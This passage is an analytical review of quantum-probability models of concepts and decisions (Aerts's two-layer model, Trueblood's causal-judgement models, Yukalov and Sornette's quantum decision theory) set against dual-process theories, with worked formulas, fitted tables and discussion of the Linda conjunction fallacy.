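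The sectors also handle negation differently. In emergent thought, "not vegetables" is a new concept with its own arrow, and the person asks whether an olive belongs to it. In logical thought, the person asks whether an olive is a vegetable and answers no. Earlier theorists doubted that "not vegetables" is a concept, since nothing is a typical example of it, and this model treats it as one only in emergent thought.

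If *m*² is the weight of logic and *n*² the weight of emergence, with *m*² + *n*² = 1, the formula for "A and B" is:

μ(A and B) = *m*²α + *n*²[½(μ(A) + μ(B)) + β cos φ]

Here μ stands for a membership weight, α for the answer that logic gives, β for the greatest possible interference and φ for the phase angle. For the olive as "fruit and vegetable", the fitted values give:

0.18 × 0.19 + 0.82 × (0.58 + 0.31 cos 57.31°) ≈ 0.03 + 0.61 ≈ 0.65

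That matches the data, and so do the other three combinations:

| Combination | Weight of logic | Answer by logic | Answer by emergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and vegetable | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Fruit and not vegetable | 1.00 | 0.34 | (no weight) | 0.34 |
| Not fruit and vegetable | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Not fruit and not vegetable | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

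The four answers given by logic add up to 1, as classical probability requires. The weight of logic ranges from 0.18 to 1 for the same people judging the same olive, and the theory doesn't explain why people would use only logic to judge "fruit and not vegetable".

Emergent thought also does not clearly distinguish "and" from "or". The arrow for "fruits and vegetables" in sector 1 is the same halfway arrow that Aerts and Sozzo used for "fruits or vegetables" in 2012. Any difference between the two phrases has to come from the logical sector or from a new choice of angles.

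### Free parameters and data

For each item, the model takes the four single weights as given and has to reproduce the four combination weights. To do this, it has:

- four weights of logic, one for each combination
- three phase angles, since the fourth follows from the others
- four values of β
- one value that fixes all four answers by logic

That makes 12 adjustable numbers for four results, with a new set for every item, so the fitted values are not the only ones that work. The data for "fruit and not vegetable" fit equally well if logic has a weight of 0 and the phase angle is about 114°, provided some of the other values also change. The weight of logic in that judgement could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1. *Quantum Structure of Negation and Conjunction in Human Thought* acknowledges that different choices are usually possible, but it still treats the fitted weights as a sign that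 emergence dominates.

Because the arrows for "fruits" and "vegetables" must be at right angles, β cannot exceed 0.42 for the olive. The formula therefore allows the olive any weight from 0.16 to nearly 1 for "fruit and vegetable", while classical probability allows only 0.16 to 0.53.

The model is much stricter when everyone agrees about one of the concepts, because then there can be no interference. All 40 people called broccoli a vegetable, and 9% called it a fruit. The highest weight the model allows for "fruit and vegetable" is the average of the two weights, 0.545, but the actual weight was 0.59. The model fails here, though it would fit if two people had answered differently. Aerts and colleagues report that the model fits almost all of their data.

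### Averaging without quantum mathematics

The regular deviations are better evidence than the fits, because Aerts and colleagues derive them from the theory before choosing any parameters. Suppose that people use only emergent thought, and that the interference is positive as often as negative, so that it cancels out over many items. Each combination then has the average of its two single weights. For "fruit", the deviation is:

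μ(A) − ½(μ(A) + μ(B)) − ½(μ(A) + μ(not B)) = −½(μ(B) + μ(not B))

The weights for a concept and its negation add up to about 1, so the deviation is about −0.5. The same reasoning gives −0.5 for the other three concepts and −1 for the four boxes together. The actual deviations are somewhat smaller, which Aerts and colleagues attribute to a minor contribution from logic.

This derivation removes the only part of the formula that comes from quantum theory. What remains is plain averaging. If people simply averaged how well an item suits the two concepts, the deviations would be the same, with no arrows or phase angles. Averaging also comes fairly close to the weights of the individual items that Aerts and colleagues single out as impossible for logic:

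| Item and combination | Single weights | Most that logic allows | Average | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: fruit and vegetable | 1.00, 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Prize bull: pet and farmyard animal | 0.13, 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Goldfish: not pet and not farmyard animal | 0.12, 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Parsley: spice and not herb | 0.54, 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
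| Olive: fruit and vegetable | 0.53, 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Desk: not home furnishing and furniture | 0.31, 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Averaging cannot fully explain the result for the olive, because an average never exceeds the larger of the two weights. The quantum model can explain it by adding positive interference. But such cases are uncommon, and with only 40 people, an excess of 0.02 over the larger weight corresponds to less than one person.

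One extra number improves the match with the mean deviations. If people averaged 81% of the time and followed logic the rest of the time, the results would be:

| Deviation | Actual mean | Averaging only | Averaging 81% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | −0.42 | −0.50 | −0.41 |
| Second concept | −0.43 | −0.50 | −0.41 |
| Negation of the first | −0.35 | −0.50 | −0.41 |
| Negation of the second | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.41 |
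| All four combinations | −0.81 | −1.00 | −0.81 |

This mixture keeps Aerts's claim that logic plays the smaller part and drops the quantum mathematics. It does not explain why the deviations are smaller for negations.

An ambiguity in the word "and" would produce nearly the same figures. "Fruits and vegetables" can mean things that are both, or it can name a shop department that includes apples. If 40% of people accept an item when it belongs to either concept and 60% only when it belongs to both, classical probability gives a deviation of −0.4 for each concept and each negation, and −0.8 for the four boxes, whatever the item. The "either" reading is natural for "fruits and vegetables" but strained for "furniture and not home furnishings", so the ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An experimenter could test for it by asking whether an item is "both a fruit and a vegetable".

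The deviations are also less constant than Aerts and colleagues believe. They sorted the values from smallest to largest, fitted a straight line and found a slope of about 0.003 with a very good fit. Sorted values nearly always lie close to a straight line, so the good fit shows little. A slope of 0.003 per item also adds up to almost 0.3 over 96 items. The published tables show that the average deviation for the four boxes differs between pairs of concepts: −0.92 for home furnishings and furniture, −0.83 for spices and herbs, −0.78 for fruits and vegetables, and −0.71 for pets and farmyard animals. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on what people are thinking about.

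### The two claimed differences from other theories

Aerts and D'Hooghe listed two differences between their layers and earlier accounts of two modes of thought. They had in mind Freud, William James, the child psychologist Jean Piaget and the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who contrasted logical thinking with thinking in stories. *A New Fundamental Evidence of Non-Classical Structure in the Combination of Natural Concepts* repeats the two differences and applies them to Sloman and Evans as well:

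- A mathematical model of experimental data defines the two layers and how they are related.
- The layers are "superposed and entangled in a standard quantum-mechanical sense", whereas earlier theories treat them as separate or parallel.

James, Sloman and Evans had no formula for how their two kinds of thinking combine. The Aerts model has one, and it also specifies what each layer does with a combined concept. But process dissociation and other two-process models have equations too, and the Aerts equations don't explain how the layers are related, because the weight of the logical layer is a free parameter, set separately for each item in each combination.

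Aerts's 2015 model doesn't support the claim that the two layers of thought are superposed, because it makes the same predictions as an ordinary mixture of two separate processes. In quantum theory, a superposition of two states differs from a mixture of them only if some measurement brings the two together, so that they can interfere. In this model, the measurement of membership acts on each sector separately, so the phases that relate the sectors cancel and the formula has no interference term between logic and emergence. The prediction for the olive is the same as if 18 people in 100 used logic and the other 82 used emergent thought, or as if each person used logic on 18% of occasions. To detect a superposition of the layers, an experimenter would need a judgement that brings both together, and the model doesn't contain one. The superposition of "fruits" with "vegetables" inside sector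 1 does affect the predictions, but it relates two concepts rather than two ways of thinking.

The layers are not entangled in the model either. Aerts and colleagues define entanglement as a relation between the parts of a compound state, and their entangled state belongs entirely to the logical sector, where it links the two copies of the olive. They introduced it because earlier versions of the model multiplied the two single weights, which treated being a fruit and being a vegetable as independent. For the olive, this would give 0.53 × 0.63 = 0.33 instead of the fitted 0.19. They also proved that the logical sector, even with entangled states, covers exactly the cases that classical probability covers, so entanglement there amounts to ordinary correlation.

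### Work since 2015

The group has since applied its methods to language. One line of research treats the words of a text as something like a gas of quantum particles. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025) extends the approach to text written by AI and argues that human and artificial cognition have converged. This research concerns the statistics of whole texts, which is far removed from how a person decides whether an olive is a fruit. Critics have published comments on it, and the group has replied.

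Research on whether concepts are entangled is closer to the earlier work. In a typical experiment, people interpret a phrase such as "the animal acts" by choosing an example of each part, perhaps a horse and whinnying. *Bell's Inequalities and Entanglement in Corpora of Italian Language* (2025) looks for the same kind of connection in collections of Italian text. The test comes from physics, where Bell's inequalities limit how closely two results can be related if each depends only on its own measurement and on shared causes. Entangled particles exceed the limit even when they are far apart.

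When one person chooses both the animal and the sound, the two choices are not separate, because the person can choose them to suit each other. Exceeding the limit is therefore unsurprising and needs no quantum explanation. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026), from outside the group, reaches a compatible conclusion by a different route. It finds that the structure of such data does not require representing concepts with entangled measurements, although there may be good reasons to do so. For example, quantum computers might handle the correlations more efficiently.

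## How dual-process and quantum accounts differ, and where they meet

Dual-process theorists explain the choice of "feminist bank teller" by the kind of process that produced it, while quantum modellers explain it by how the person represented the two statements, particularly whether the person could consider them together.

| | Dual-process theories | Quantum models of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| What is divided | Kinds of process | Ways of representing events |
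| Time and effort | Type 2 processes need working memory and are usually slow | No role in the basic models |
| What counts as an error | A departure from logic or classical probability | The same for most problems, disputed where context changes a question |
| Main data | Belief bias, the selection task, effects of load, time pressure and ability | Order effects, the QQ equality, conjunction and disjunction fallacies |

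The two accounts could both be true of the same judgement. Trueblood, Yearsley and Pothos (2017), in *A Quantum Probability Framework for Human Probabilistic Inference*, place quantum models at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level. A theory at that level describes what a person computes and why, without specifying the steps, whereas dual-process theories are mostly about the steps. Trueblood and colleagues allow that a diffusion process, in which evidence builds up over time, might produce the quantum probabilities.

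Quantum cognition researchers connect their models to mental effort. A classical representation has to cover every combination of events, so it needs a great deal of memory or experience as the number of events grows. If all the events are incompatible, two dimensions are enough for a quantum representation, but the person has to consider the events one at a time.

Sloman's rule-based system works step by step, while his associative system takes in many things at once. The quantum account reverses this contrast, because taking events one at a time is easy and intuitive, and considering them all together is demanding. Trueblood and colleagues compare their simplest model to Evans's principle that people consider one possibility at a time, but in Evans's theory that principle also limits careful reasoning.

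### Linda under load, in a different order and after practice

| Change | Dual-process prediction | Quantum prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory load | More fallacies | None from the quantum rules alone; more fallacies if load stops people considering both statements together | Load lowers accuracy on syllogisms; the proposed link between load and quantum representations is untested in Trueblood and colleagues' experiments |
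| Judging "bank teller" first | Nothing specific | Fewer fallacies | One experiment agrees, but tests of question order by Boyer-Kassem and colleagues disagree with the simplest models |
| Training or familiarity | Fewer fallacies | Fewer fallacies, and smaller order effects | Several studies found fewer fallacies |

*The rational status of quantum cognition* (Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier experiments in which training reduced the conjunction fallacy. Franca Agnoli and David Krantz reduced it in 1989 with a short lesson on the algebra of sets. Other researchers did so by teaching people to fill in two-by-two tables, or by giving them feedback while they learned to judge a conjunction directly instead of combining judgements of its parts. Pothos and colleagues think such training leads people to put both statements into one classical space. A dual-process theorist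 would say that it taught people a rule or reminded them to use one, and we cannot tell from the fallacy rates which explanation is right.

A load experiment can't separate the two accounts either. If memorizing a pattern of dots made more people choose the conjunction, the load might have stopped them from reasoning, or from holding the two statements in mind together. Question order is a better test, because Busemeyer and colleagues' quantum model links the conjunction fallacy to order effects. If practice makes two questions compatible, meaning that people can consider them jointly, the model predicts that the fallacy and the order effect should disappear together, whereas dual-process theories give no reason to expect this.

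### A scale from quantum to classical

Trueblood and colleagues looked for such a shift in judgements about causes. They used three yes-or-no events, two causes and one effect, such as dieting, exercising and losing weight. Their models differ in which of these events a person can consider together. The last column shows how well each model fitted their first experiment, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and a gap of 10 usually counts as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model.

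| Model | Events a person can consider together | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | None | −25.2 |
| Two-dimensional with noise | None, but other knowledge slightly affects each judgement | −39.0 |
| Four-dimensional, causes incompatible | Each cause with the effect | −4.0 |
| Four-dimensional, causes compatible | The two causes | −42.6 |
| Eight-dimensional (classical) | All three | −25.3 |

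In that experiment, 58 students learned about an invented species of shrimp or ant. Most of the shrimp had a high level of a certain neurotransmitter, a few had an accelerated sleep cycle, and each of these features caused high body weight. The students then judged the weight of newly caught animals. Their answers scored 1 for "high", 0 for "low" and 0.5 for "equally likely".

When participants learned that a shrimp had a lot of the neurotransmitter and then that its sleep was normal, the average score was 0.42, compared with 0.68 when they learned the same facts in the opposite order. The later fact counted for more. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because both facts stayed on the screen. Order made no difference when the two facts pointed the same way, but those scores were so close to 0 or 1 that they had little room to change.

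It is hard to choose between the two best models in the table. The one with the lowest score treats the causes as compatible, so it predicts that their order won't matter, which contradicts one of the clearest results of the experiment. The other, the noisy two-dimensional model, does predict the order effect. These two models also did best when Trueblood and colleagues fitted them to half the students and predicted the answers of the other half, so their success was probably not just due to flexibility.

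In the second experiment, another 58 students gave probabilities from 0 to 100, so the models could be fitted to each person separately. The classical model fit 23 of them best, the four-dimensional model 20, and the noisy two-dimensional model 15. These classifications are uncertain because the four-dimensional model has about ten adjustable parameters and each person answered only 12 different questions.

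The correlations between effects are better evidence. The simplest model predicts both reciprocity, where people judge A given B to be as probable as B given A, and memorylessness, where only the latest fact affects their judgement. Both predictions follow from the same assumption, so the two patterns should occur in the same people, and they did. However, people who answered carelessly would have departed from both patterns, which would also produce a correlation. Trueblood and colleagues adjusted for how widely each person's answers varied, but this may not have removed the problem.

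The third experiment tested the link with dual-process theory. Sixty students answered similar questions in six blocks and then took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem, that each have a tempting wrong answer. Twenty students got none right, 19 got one or two, and 21 got all three.

At the start, the noisy two-dimensional model fitted the low and middle scorers much better than the other two did, while the four-dimensional and classical models fitted the high scorers better. By the last blocks, all three models fitted the low scorers about equally well, but the two-dimensional model still fitted the middle scorers best. Order effects were larger among low and middle scorers and shrank with practice. Neither practice nor test scores distinguished the four-dimensional model from the classical one.

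Trueblood and colleagues explain how practice could change a representation. They had told the students that 90% of the shrimp had a high level of the neurotransmitter and 10% had accelerated sleep. Since both features cause the same effect, a student might guess that they usually go together, and that a shrimp has both or neither 70% of the time. That is impossible, because features with these frequencies must differ in at least 80% of the shrimp. The probability of accelerated sleep without the neurotransmitter would be:

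½ × (1 − 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.7) = −0.25

Classical probabilities cannot be negative, so the student cannot have a consistent classical representation of the two features. But the questions repeatedly described shrimp with one feature and not the other, which could teach students to lower their guesses. In line with this, the low scorers' judgements changed most on questions about one cause given the other.

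On this explanation, low scorers became more classical by learning a fact about shrimp, without necessarily becoming more reflective. The experiment also didn't time the answers or load working memory. The test scores suggest that people who resist tempting answers tend to have more classical representations, but they don't show that these people deliberated. Bago and De Neys found that people who reason correctly often do so before deliberating.

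In dual-process theory, practice can turn a deliberate process into an automatic one, whereas in Trueblood and colleagues' account it gives people a more complete representation, whether or not using that representation takes effort. A practised person could therefore reason both classically and quickly, which would fit De Neys's idea of logical intuitions.

### Aerts's layers and the two types

Aerts matched the two accounts more directly in *Quantum Theory and Conceptuality*, where he wrote that quantum conceptual thought, the layer in which new concepts emerge, roughly corresponds to Type 1 thought, and classical logical thought to Type 2. But he noted that dual-process theory rests on experiments about many aspects of thinking, whereas he and D'Hooghe had derived their layers from the mathematics of a model of concepts. He did not expect the two divisions to correspond exactly, and left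 a proper comparison for later.

He used only one feature of Type 1 thought, its tendency to fit whatever a person encounters into a story. Someone who reads the word "bank" may think of money, while a keen angler may think of a riverbank. For a moment both meanings may be possible, and then the reader settles on one. Aerts described this as the collapse of a quantum state, but ordinary accounts of ambiguous words also have the reader settling on one meaning, so the example does not favour the quantum description.

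An experiment could test whether the emergent layer matches Type 1 thinking. If it does, its weight in Aerts's formula should rise when people judge olives or ashtrays under a memory load or a short deadline. The layers lack the types' defining features, since Aerts and D'Hooghe do not define conceptual thought by its independence from working memory. By 2015, *A New Fundamental Evidence of Non-Classical Structure in the Combination of Natural Concepts* was stressing how the layers differ from Sloman's and Evans's divisions.

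### Utility plus attraction

V. I. Yukalov and Didier Sornette have developed quantum decision theory since 2008. It concerns choices between options such as lotteries, and it looks more like a dual-process theory than the other quantum models do. The probability of choosing an option is the sum of two terms:

p = f + q

The utility term, *f*, is the option's share of the total expected value. The attraction term, *q*, covers feelings, context and bias. Favre, Wittwer and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices*, use the example of a choice between a 40% chance of 50 Swiss francs and a certain 10 francs. The gamble is worth 20 francs on average, so its *f* is 20/30, or 0.67, and the certain option's is 0.33. The probabilities of choosing each option add up to 1, and so do the utility terms, so the attraction terms must add up to 0. If the certain option is more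 attractive by the typical amount of 0.25, the probability of choosing the gamble falls to 0.42 and that of choosing the certain option rises to 0.58, which reverses the preference.

The attraction term *q* is the interference between different routes to a choice. While choosing, the person leaves another question unsettled, such as whether the experimenter will play fair, and each possible answer to that question provides one route.

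The figure of 0.25 is called the quarter law. Favre and colleagues derive it by assuming that, for lack of other information, *q* is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. They multiply each positive value by its probability density, ½, and add up the results to get ¼. But this total counts every negative value as zero. The average size of a number spread evenly between −1 and 1 is ½, so the derivation doesn't give the typical size of the attraction term.

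Yukalov and Yukalova (2026) give a better argument in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, and it does not use quantum theory. An attractive option's *q* must lie between 0 and 1 − *f*, because the probability *f* + *q* cannot exceed 1. With no information about *f*, they set *f* to ½, so *q* lies between 0 and ½, and the midpoint of that range is ¼.

Interference also limits how much attraction can raise an option's probability, and the quarter law can exceed that limit. In Favre and colleagues' equations, if the two routes have lengths *a* and *b*, the utility term is proportional to *a*² + *b*² and the attraction term, on the same scale, is at most 2*ab*, which is never larger than *a*² + *b*². So attraction can at most double an option's probability, for example from an *f* of 0.10 to 0.20, whereas the quarter law would raise it to 0.35.

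In Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, players who knew their opponent's move cooperated at an average rate of 9.5% across the two possible moves, while 37% cooperated without knowing it. Adding 25 points for interference gives 34.5%, which is close to 37%, but interference could at most double the 9.5%, so it cannot produce a rate that high. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) presents this kind of paradox, along with the conjunction fallacy, as something the theory explains without fitting any parameters.

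Tests on lotteries have produced attraction terms near a quarter in size. Favre and colleagues analysed 27 people's choices between a certain sum and a chance of 50 francs, with 200 choices each, and found that the risky option's attraction term was about −0.29 for the group. They thought the law needed refining to describe individuals, who varied more. Across 18 of Kahneman and Tversky's lottery problems, Yukalov and Yukalova report an average size of 0.27. When two lotteries are about equally valuable, the law predicts a split of about 75 to 25. Kahneman and Tversky devised their problems to reveal preferences that expected utility can't explain, so large departures from an even split are not surprising. *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory* (2018) replaces the quarter with a more exact typical value and extends the tests to losses.

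*Quantification of emotions in decision making* (Yukalov, 2022) links the two terms to the dual-process literature, associating the utility term *f* with slow, controlled, logical thinking and the attraction term with fast, intuitive, emotional thinking. But Evans and Stanovich define Type 1 by autonomy and Type 2 by its use of working memory, so emotion would at most be one example of Type 1. Also, *f* is only a ratio of values, so it does not measure how long people took to work it out or how much effort they spent.

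The sum of two terms is not specific to quantum theory either. Suppose a person uses a deliberate process half the time and an intuitive process the other half. If the deliberate process picks the gamble with probability 0.67 and the intuitive one with probability 0.17, the overall probability is 0.42, as in the example with the francs. For any mixture of two processes, the probability of each option can be written as one process's probability plus a correction, and the corrections add up to zero across the options.

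Dual-process modellers have built similar mixtures without quantum theory. *Risk as Challenge* (2019) describes a 2010 model by Mukherjee that takes a weighted average of an affective and a cognitive evaluation. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) represents System 1 with the Luce choice rule, in which an option's probability is its share of the total value. Yukalov uses the same rule for the rational term, so a formula for choice probabilities does not show which kind of thinking produced them.

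Yukalov has since given up the quantum part of his theory. His 2022 paper restates the theory without quantum formulas, partly because few researchers know the mathematics. His 2026 paper with Yukalova argues that the brain is a classical object and needs a classical theory. Yukalov and Yukalova also object that quantum models have many parameters, which researchers fit to the same experiments the models are meant to explain. The first objection doesn't apply to Trueblood and colleagues, who use only the mathematics of quantum theory and assume classical nerve cells. The second is fair for models with nearly as many parameters as data points, but not for the QQ equality, which has no parameters.

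### Whether quantum judgements are irrational

The usual answer to the Linda problem is consistent with quantum probability, but that alone does not make it reasonable. Pothos and colleagues therefore apply a standard often used to defend classical probability. A rational person should not accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

Suppose a person gives "feminist bank teller" a probability of 0.31 and "bank teller" a probability of 0.03. They should be willing to pay 31 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and to sell for 3 cents a ticket worth $1 if she is a bank teller. These two trades leave them 28 cents down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, they collect $1 and pay out $1. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, they pay out $1 and collect nothing. Otherwise no more money changes hands. They lose at least 28 cents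 in every case.

Pothos and colleagues reply that the second ticket may concern a different question. If thinking about feminism changes what "bank teller" means, Linda could count as a bank teller in that context but not when someone asks only whether she is a bank teller. The first ticket could then pay out while the second did not, leaving the person 72 cents ahead, so a loss is no longer certain. Pothos and colleagues show that quantum probabilities meet the same betting conditions as classical ones if incompatible questions count as different questions in different contexts. Classical probability can avoid the certain loss in the same way, by using a separate set of events for each context.

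To test whether context changes the question, they ran an experiment with 1,838 people recruited online. One group estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, with the question on its own screen. Another group saw it on the same screen as questions about feminists and feminist bank tellers. Converted back from the logarithms used in the analysis, the typical answers were about 9 in the first group and 11 in the second. A similar problem described Julie, a karate black belt waiting alone for a bus. People thought she was more likely to be scared when they were also asked about a car about to crush her (roughly 21 in 100) than when they were also asked about a lost kitten (roughly 15 in 100).

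The differences were statistically significant but small, and Pothos and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. A neighbouring question can shift an estimate without changing what the words mean, for instance by bringing other examples to mind. The experiment also creates a difficulty for their defence, because it assumes that "bank teller" has its feminist meaning whenever it appears on the same screen as the conjunction. Yet most of Tversky and Kahneman's students judged the conjunction more probable even when the two statements appeared together. Even in quantum probability, a conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts within a single context.

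Pothos and colleagues concede that the usual answer to the Linda problem is an error about the world. Sloman pointed out to them that a registry could, in effect, settle whether someone is a bank teller, whatever else has been asked. Pothos and colleagues think people go wrong by treating an ordinary question as if its meaning depended on context, perhaps as a shortcut that saves memory.

It can sometimes be reasonable to judge two events together more likely than one of them alone. Suppose a baby sleeps on her front 90% of the time, but checking on her wakes her and she rolls over. Her parents can reasonably think "on her front at ten and on her back at eleven" more likely than "on her back at eleven", if the first requires a check at ten and the second does not. Or suppose a boy hears his parents discuss whether "Bubbles" will have a heart attack, and thinks they mean his fish. When they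 mention the supermarket, he realises that Bubbles is his grandfather. He can then sensibly give "Bubbles will go to the supermarket and have a heart attack" a higher probability than he earlier gave to a heart attack alone.

Both examples are sound, but they need only ordinary probability and a carefully stated question. The Bubbles case is close to Gigerenzer and Regier's argument that people may answer a different question from the one the experimenter intended. Pothos and colleagues prefer the quantum version because it also specifies how the meanings in different contexts are related. This helps describe judgements, but the betting argument doesn't depend on it.

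On the Linda problem, the quantum account is close to Evans's 1984 theory. In both, a person can reason consistently and still be wrong because of how they represented the problem. Evans attributes the mistake to information that never seemed relevant, and the quantum account to two questions that the person cannot consider together. Tversky and Kahneman's interviews don't fit either explanation well, since most of the students had noticed the overlap between the two statements about Linda.
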